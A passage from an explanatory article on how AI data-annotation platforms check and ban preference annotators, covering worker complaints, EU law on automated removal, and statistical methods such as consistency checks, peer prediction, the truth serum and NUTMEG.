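| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 0 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

"Not shown" means that the researchers found too little evidence to award the point, so the platform may still meet the standard. Workers on Mechanical Turk, which scored zero, can still get a decision reversed, for instance, because requesters can withdraw a rejection. A platform that answers the researchers' questions can also supply evidence that other platforms don't disclose, so part of a high score may reflect cooperation.

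The ratings show that platforms can change their rules easily. Elharefa, an Egyptian platform, rose from 1 point to 8 after it rewrote its terms of service. Elharefa and Terawork, a freelance marketplace, now give workers the right to redo a rejected job at least once. In annotation, this right would suit written explanations better than gold questions, because a second attempt at a gold question would be a guess with one option removed.

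### Low pay and short deadlines

Other hardships in this work have little to do with quality control. Two-thirds of respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid when there were no tasks. Respondents' median wage was $15 an hour. Only 22 had calculated their hourly earnings with waiting time included, and about 16 of them (73%) believed they had fallen below the minimum wage for some period.

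Pay can also fall without any change in the annotator's scores. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) relays an essay in which the Yale researcher Julián Posada describes a designer labelling videos for Meta at $21 an hour. The project ended, and days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16.

People can also lose access to a platform for reasons unrelated to their work or how it is scored. Remotasks closed in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. Scale AI said it had given three weeks' notice, then admitted that the Kenyan workers never received it because of "operational errors".

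According to Infobae, Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims in California over unpaid wages and expenses, while denying that they broke the law. By 17 November 2026, a judge had given the settlement provisional but not final approval. Final approval wouldn't establish whether any particular suspension was fair.

Deadlines are harder to separate from scoring. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert on a project for a leading AI lab says that the client sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for work that ran over. She lost money because of the time limit, whatever the quality of her answers. But rushed annotators will also make more mistakes and do worse on gold questions. More than 60% of respondents to the American survey at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them to someone else because they had too little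 time. On some platforms, doing so can itself lead to a ban.

An automated quality check combined with a deadline can put an annotator's pay at risk. A teacher with a doctorate told AlgorithmWatch about spending two hours revising a document for Outlier. The system then flagged two problems that had to be fixed before time ran out. The teacher fixed one but couldn't find the other, and risked getting nothing for the whole task. The check blocked submission, and the deadline left no time to ask what was wrong.

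### The complaints against Outlier

On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over tracking of workers on Outlier. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (noyb, 2026) puts the number of freelancers on the platform at more than 900,000. Each complaint is on behalf of one person (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Two went to the Austrian data protection authority and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch authorities. Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no single authority leads the case and the four authorities could reach different conclusions.

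The complaints are based partly on research by DiPLab, a group that studies platform work, and Reversing.Works, a technical collective. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), an article from the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia, describes their study, which includes 35 interviews, and reports 16 tracking tools. According to Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026), the complaints mention up to 19, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the records could be turned into a video of a whole work session.

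Such records could help an annotator accused of careless work if they show that she scrolled through both responses and paused to think, but she would first need to get them. Four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and according to the complaints, none received an answer.

According to *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, Outlier uses an automated system to assign tasks based on data about workers' performance and behaviour. The platform releases tasks in batches that several workers can see at once, and anyone who doesn't click in time earns nothing. If performance data does affect who sees which tasks, an annotator with a low score could lose most of her work without being formally suspended, and so have no decision to appeal. noyb has asked the authorities to examine how the platform assigns tasks, which could show whether this happens.

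DiPLab researcher Thomas Le Bonniec told Reuters that, according to interviewees, Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked 16 of those hours would have 4.8 minutes per task. Such a bonus encourages annotators to hurry, even though the quality checks penalise them for the mistakes hurrying causes.

Scale AI called the allegations unfounded and inaccurate the next day, according to Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. The company said that it had disclosed its practices to workers, who had to consent. It said it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. A separate tool records time and screen activity on certain projects, and contributors switch it on themselves, according to the company. These purposes are reasonable, given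 the trade in Outlier accounts, but they don't address the claim about the four unanswered requests.

*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) examined Scale AI's August 2026 notice about the screen-recording tool, which takes an image about once a minute. Automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, and in severe cases a single image is enough. The company deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, so they may be gone by the time an annotator wants to use them as proof of careful work.

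The notice also says that Scale AI's legal ground for screen monitoring under EU data protection law is "legitimate interests", not consent. This ground requires weighing the company's needs against the rights of the person it monitors. Annotators can refuse the recording, but then they can't do paid work on projects that require it. As of 3 November 2026, no regulator had found that Scale AI broke the law.

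### EU law on automated removal

Two EU laws are relevant to automated bans. Article 22 of the older one, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A permanent ban from someone's main source of income would probably have such an effect, but a three-day ban from one project might not.

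Article 22 still allows a company to use an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if the law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 should therefore give an annotator in the EU a way to dispute a serious automated ban, even when it doesn't forbid the ban.

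The word "solely" is the main weakness. A company can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because an employee approved the ban, even if the employee only clicked a button. On many platforms, too, one company calculates the score and another decides whom to exclude. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. By the same reasoning, a platform may be responsible for a quality score that requesters use to shut people out.

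The GDPR also gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month, and to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that fall under Article 22. The four Outlier workers tried to use this right.

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, or any decision that does equivalent harm. A platform could still use gold questions and agreement scores to flag an annotator, but software alone couldn't suspend her account. It is less clear whether a ten-day ban from one project counts as restricting an account or as equivalent harm.

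Article 11 covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports. If such a decision restricts, suspends or terminates an account, or refuses payment for completed work, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can talk to a contact person with the authority to deal with the matter and can ask for a review, and the platform must reply to that request in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that isn't possible, offer compensation.

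Had these rules applied, the Outlier annotator who waited three months could have had a reasoned reply within two weeks of asking, without needing a friendly manager. Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* quotes Outlier's terms, which allow it to deactivate accounts "immediately without prior notice for any reason". That would be hard to reconcile with a duty to give written reasons.

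Human involvement doesn't guarantee a fair result, because an employee who sees only a low agreement score will probably confirm the ban. The Directive requires platforms to give the staff who oversee automated systems the training and authority to override them, but it doesn't specify what evidence they should consider. The written reason for a ban could also be no more than "Your agreement score fell below 80%". An annotator could dispute the calculation, but she wouldn't learn from it whether the majority was right.

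EU states have until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. A directive generally creates no duties for private companies until a state has done so, so an annotator's position will depend on when and how her country acts.

### Annotators without this protection

The Directive applies only to platform work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based. The GDPR reaches somewhat further, since a company with an establishment in the EU may have to follow it for workers elsewhere. But neither usually covers an annotator in Kenya or India who works for an American vendor. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, reports that data workers are disproportionately concentrated in the Global South, so most of them are probably outside the rules. The rules also don't cover the Outlier annotator in India or the Americans who described their suspensions.

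Someone in Nairobi who rents a German account is in an even worse position, because he works outside the EU and can't easily ask for a review without revealing that the account isn't his.

Even within the EU, some annotators are only partly covered. The Directive is aimed at digital labour platforms, which it defines as using automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. An outsourcing firm that employs staff in an office may fall outside that definition, though ordinary dismissal law normally protects its employees. The duty to give written reasons applies only if an automated system took or supported the decision. A requester who stops sending work to a freelancer after reading her answers and disliking them may not have to explain anything.

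Fairwork notes that state regulation covers online work platforms only partially. Legislatures outside the EU often look to it when they write digital rights for workers, according to *Data Laws at Work* (2025), so similar rules may spread. Until they do, an annotator there who loses her account mostly has to rely on whatever appeal the platform offers.

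## Checking effort without penalising disagreement

An appeal helps annotators only after they have lost something, but requesters can avoid many wrongful removals by checking whether annotators did the work instead of whether they agree with others. *How Humans Help LLMs*, a 2025 paper on monitoring and paying preference annotators, assumes that annotators mean well but will start answering at random to save effort if nobody monitors them. On that assumption, dropping the checks altogether would be risky.

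### Gold questions with a defensible answer

The simplest change is to keep only gold questions whose answers the requester can justify from the guideline or from a fact anyone can look up. This fits the evidence from Liu and colleagues, who tested effort on clear cases.

Someone has to write and defend the answer to each gold question. At ten minutes each, 100 questions would take about 17 hours. Pairs with a clearly better response also stand out in a dataset full of close calls, so an annotator could learn to read carefully only when one response looks obviously bad.

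*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a test that needs no answer key, designed for chatbot users rather than hired annotators. Two models with a known gap in performance respond to the same prompt, and choosing the stronger model's response counts as a sign of good annotation. However, the weaker model will sometimes give the better response. Suppose the stronger model's response is better in 80% of pairs. An annotator who picks the better response 90% of the time will choose the stronger model 74% of the time, while someone choosing at random will do so 50% of the time. The requester would need several dozen choices from each person to tell the two apart reliably. If the stronger model also writes longer responses, the test will penalise people who prefer short ones.

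### Asking the same question twice

A requester can also show an annotator the same pair again much later, with the order of the responses swapped. Someone who always clicks the left-hand response will contradict herself every time, and someone who chooses at random will do so half the time. An annotator who has a clear preference but clicks the wrong button 10% of the time will repeat her choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), whether or not other annotators agree with her.

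Ten repeats for every 100 tasks add 10% to the cost. The main weakness is that an annotator can pass by following a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer response.

Careful people may also be less consistent than requesters expect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people gave scores on a 100-point scale. A PRISM annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator rated the harmfulness of two similar requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

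The typical PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of the similar pairs they rated, and the typical PluriHarms annotator did so on 37%. The PRISM figure is hard to interpret, because only 20% of all the similar pairs in that dataset had scores that far apart. A few annotators with many consistent pairs could explain the gap between the two PRISM figures. Even so, a strict consistency rule might remove a large share of ordinary annotators.

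The researchers examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given identical text clearly different scores. They judged that the annotator had no real opinion in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. For example, one person gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. She could have read it carefully both times and found it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

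Filtering annotators by consistency can also change the labels. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't contradict herself by 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models. It would be safer to repeat only clear items and treat contradictions as a reason to review an annotator's work.

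### Written reasons and expert review

Consistency checks also miss differences in interpretation. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Their written reasons would reveal this, and the requester could then clarify the guideline.

Whichever response the annotator chose, a reviewer should check whether the annotator's reason refers to something in the responses and supports the choice. In *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), a study of how people judge fairness, the 10% of participants who wrote the most detailed and persuasive reasons received a $5 "rationale bonus". Writing a justification also gave people more time to think. But a bonus for detail encourages padding, and a reviewer may find reasons more persuasive when she already agrees with them.

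If each reason takes one minute to write, 1,000 comparisons take annotators nearly 17 extra hours. Auditing a tenth of the reasons at two minutes each adds more than three hours. Annotators can also ask a language model for a plausible reason, so this check works best alongside others.

Expert review can protect annotators who would otherwise fail an agreement check, but reviewing every disagreement would be expensive. If five careful annotators each click the wrong button 10% of the time, at least one will dissent on 41% of completely clear pairs. It would be cheaper to review only ten dissenting answers from each annotator with a low agreement score. If 50 of a project's 1,000 annotators had low scores, the expert would read 500 answers.

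The expert should decide, without seeing the vote count, whether a careful reader could defend the answer under the guideline. Asking which response the expert prefers would only add another opinion. Random clickers can pass this check on contested pairs, because both answers are defensible. The review should also include some pairs with clear answers, where a random clicker would make mistakes that are hard to defend.

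### Paying for honest minority answers

Some payment rules are meant to reward annotators for reporting honestly even when they expect to be in the minority. Peer prediction, for example, uses each annotator's report to forecast a colleague's report, and pays the annotator according to the forecast's accuracy.

Suppose 20% of responses contain a subtle error. Annotators report an error in 60% of those responses and, by mistake, in 10% of the others. An annotator who thinks she has found an error should believe there is a 60% chance she is right and a 40% chance that a colleague will also report one. An annotator who finds nothing should expect a colleague to report an error only 15% of the time.

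Paying annotators for matching answers would give an annotator who found an error a reason to hide it. Under peer prediction, the requester converts a report of "error" into a 40% forecast that a colleague will report an error, and a report of "no error" into a 15% forecast. The annotator earns 100 × (1 − (x − f)²) points, where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the colleague reports an error and 0 otherwise.

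| What the annotator believes | Average pay for an honest report | Average pay for a false report |
|---|---|---|
| The response has an error | 76 | 70 |
| The response has no error | 87 | 81 |

Honest reporting now earns more points in both cases, provided that the colleague is honest and the requester knows all these probabilities, which requesters rarely do. Annotators can also gain by colluding, because if everyone always reports "no error", each earns 98 points, compared with an average of 85 for honest work.

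Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while workers on a flat fee were more truthful. This was a hard test for peer prediction, because people played many rounds and telling the truth took no effort. A later experiment tested a related scheme called peer betting. Participants were asked which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra unpaid tasks to get clues. Those who bet on other people's answers did more of these tasks than those on a flat fee, but fewer than those paid for being right. This is encouraging evidence about effort, though the question had a correct answer.

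The Bayesian truth serum does not require the requester to know the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else's answers will divide. One part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The other part is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's actual share to its average predicted share. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), half of the people choose an answer. If the average prediction was 25%, those who chose it score ln(50/25), or 0.69, on the second part. If it was 75%, they score −0.41.

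The annotator who found an error expects 40% of people to report one. She also knows that those who found nothing will predict only 15%, so she expects the average prediction to be about 25%. Error reports should therefore be more common than predicted, and reporting the error should earn her a good score even though she expects to be in the minority.

*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) notes that the argument assumes people start with the same general expectations. The original version also needs a large group. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports that honesty is not always the best strategy with three respondents, and that the penalty has no limit if someone predicts a share of 0% or 100%. Later versions work with two or three people but have their own restrictions.

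Experiments with the truth serum have often had good results, but Lehmann points out that most of them told participants only that honesty would earn them the most. In one study, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when no money was at stake and 47% after receiving this assurance, while people who gave real money donated 44%. The assurance worked, but the result doesn't show whether the scoring formula did. In another experiment, people saw only their scores, without the assurance, and gradually claimed to recognise fewer made-up names. Lehmann considers this evidence that the serum itself can work, but he doesn't yet recommend using such mechanisms in practice.

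There is little evidence on these methods from preference labelling. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses the truth serum as a way to obtain honest feedback for RLHF. *Effort-aware Fairness* paid people a $5 "honesty bonus" for high truth-serum scores, but they were judging fairness rather than labelling preferences. Other recent work applies the methods to language models. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses the serum with groups of 64 to discourage a model from telling users what they want to hear. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train models, but its proof that honesty is rewarded when judges have different expectations requires groups much larger than a panel of three to five annotators.

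### The surprisingly popular answer

Predictions can also help a requester choose the label. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people chose another.

Suppose ten annotators compare responses A and B, and A contains an error that is easy to miss. Seven choose A and predict on average that 90% of the group will do the same. The three who found the error choose B, but they predict that 80% of the group will choose A because they know others may miss the error.

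| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 87% | 13% |
| Actual votes | 70% | 30% |

B has more votes than predicted, so it wins despite losing the majority vote. The rule works here because the people who found the error could also predict what the others would think.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 two-way questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, the one study that used Mechanical Turk workers. Predictions in that study were mostly close to an even split, so they gave the rule less information to use.

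The method relies on the question having a best answer and on people having enough evidence between them to find it. It can be misleading on a question of taste. If 60% of people prefer the long answer about the necklace but people predict that 70% will, the short answer is surprisingly popular only because people overestimated how many others like long answers.

The rule can also fail with small panels. Suppose five annotators all know the right answer, each has a 10% chance of clicking the wrong button, and all correctly predict that 90% of people will choose the right answer. A single slip gives the wrong answer 20% of the vote, double its predicted share, so the rule selects it. This would happen on at least 41% of items, while a majority vote would be wrong on less than 1%. Prelec and colleagues report good results from small groups in simulations, but their simulated voters were uncertain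 about the answer.

Annotators can also manipulate the result. In the ten-person example, if two of those who chose A predicted 0% for it instead of 90%, the average prediction would fall to 69% and A would win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

A requester can use soft labels to keep the distribution of votes instead of choosing one answer, but this also keeps the spam. If 20% of the votes come from random clickers, a question that divides careful people 95 to 5 will appear to divide them 86 to 14, which makes a clear question look more contested. Small panels add error even without spam. When opinion is split 60 to 40, a panel of five will match that split exactly only 35% of the time.

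A developer can train a model to predict how each annotator would answer, then average the predictions for any group. This preserves information about who disagreed as well as how many did. However, it requires many answers from each person and a record of who gave them, and the model will learn careless habits as readily as carefully considered views.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) is meant to remove spam while keeping disagreement between groups. It extends MACE, which assumes that each item has one true answer. NUTMEG allows a separate true answer for each group, such as an age group, and assumes that annotators give their own group's answer unless they are spamming. It estimates the groups' answers and each annotator's reliability together.

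The researchers tested NUTMEG on simulated data from 150 annotators, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. There were 500 items, each with two possible answers and five annotations. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid-Skene and MACE became worse at recovering the minority's answers. NUTMEG recovered both groups' answers well, though it was less accurate for the minority. Raising the spam rate from zero to 25% lowered its accuracy for the minority by about 4% on average.

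NUTMEG also estimated annotators' reliability more accurately than MACE, with a correlation of 0.81 between estimated and true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE. This could matter a great deal to a careful annotator in the minority whose access depends on such a score.

NUTMEG needs many more annotations per item when a group is small. With 10% spam and disagreement on a fifth of the items, it was 92% accurate for a group that made up 30% of annotators when each item had five annotations. For a group that made up 10%, NUTMEG needed more than 15 annotations per item to do as well. With five randomly assigned annotators, 59% of items would have nobody from the smaller group, and even with 15 annotators, 21% would have nobody. Ivey and colleagues recommend ensuring that each group covers enough items instead of collecting more annotations from everyone.

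These simulations favour NUTMEG because the artificial annotators fit its assumptions, whereas members of real groups also disagree with one another. In a test on real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on majority labels, MACE labels or individual annotators' answers. There was no significant difference for offensiveness ratings. NUTMEG also requires data on each annotator's group, so requesters may have to collect personal information that annotators would rather keep private.

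### More items or more annotators

Requesters with a fixed budget have to choose between labelling more items and getting more opinions on each. In March 2026 Google Research published Korn and Welty's *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of its work on this choice. They argue that the usual one to five annotators per item are often too few, and that tests meant to capture the range of opinion often need more than ten.

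The underlying study, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), simulated human answers based on several real datasets and two AI models, one that answered as people did and one with added errors. The researchers varied the total number of human answers from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500, then checked whether a test could detect that the first model was better.

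The table shows the smallest total that gave a statistically significant result at one level of added error, and the number of annotators per item that gave the strongest result with that total.

| Dataset | Majority answer: total | Majority answer: per item | Distribution: total | Distribution: per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
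| Offensive language in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 possible answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 possible answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

If the requester wants to know how often a model matches the majority, labelling more items usually helps more than adding annotators to each item. Measuring the distribution of opinions on an item requires many annotators. With a true split of 60 to 40, the share measured by five annotators has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for 100 annotators.

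Copying the largest numbers directly would be a mistake, because 1,000 answers at 120 per item cover only about eight comments, far too few to represent what people write online. The best number of annotators per item also depends on the statistical test. With the same totals, Pandita and colleagues got the narrowest confidence intervals for the distribution measure with one to eight annotators per item. They had not checked their recommendations by collecting new data from people.

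Other studies show how much the best number of ratings per item depends on the study design. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible on a fixed budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. It compared only one rating with two, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from much larger panels.

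Annotators' habits can increase the number of ratings needed per item. A strict annotator tends to be strict on every item, so her ratings are not independent of one another. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits, the best number of ratings per item on one measure rose from 40 to 100 for DICES and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments.

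All these studies are about testing finished systems. The best division could be different for training a reward model, because the model can learn from many similar pairs even when each has only one label.

### Costs and the need for one answer

Most of these methods cost more than a majority vote. Moving from 5 annotators per item to 20 quadruples the labelling bill, and expert review requires skilled labour. A requester could limit the cost by using larger panels only for a random sample of pairs and for pairs that seem contested. Even then, a small project may reasonably decide to spend its money on better guidelines instead.

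A guideline may also require a single answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgement, providing evidence, and having authority over what the system should do. InstructGPT is its main example of the first role, because OpenAI selected people partly for their agreement with its researchers. When a company hires annotators to apply its policy, soft labels would train the model partly on answers that break that policy. The requester still has a reason to read the dissenters' explanations, which may reveal a rule that is unclear or produces bad results.

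Keeping annotators' disagreement doesn't tell the developer how a chatbot should behave. If 60% of people want a long answer and 40% want a short one, someone still has to decide what the chatbot will do. Better incentives for annotators may not help either, since *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that making a training method resistant to strategic answers can make the resulting model worse.

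The developer may need one policy for everyone on some questions, such as whether to help with a dangerous request. On others, the chatbot could ask what the user wants, or give a short answer and offer more detail. A developer who has kept the votes can see which questions divide people, and so which ones might justify these options.
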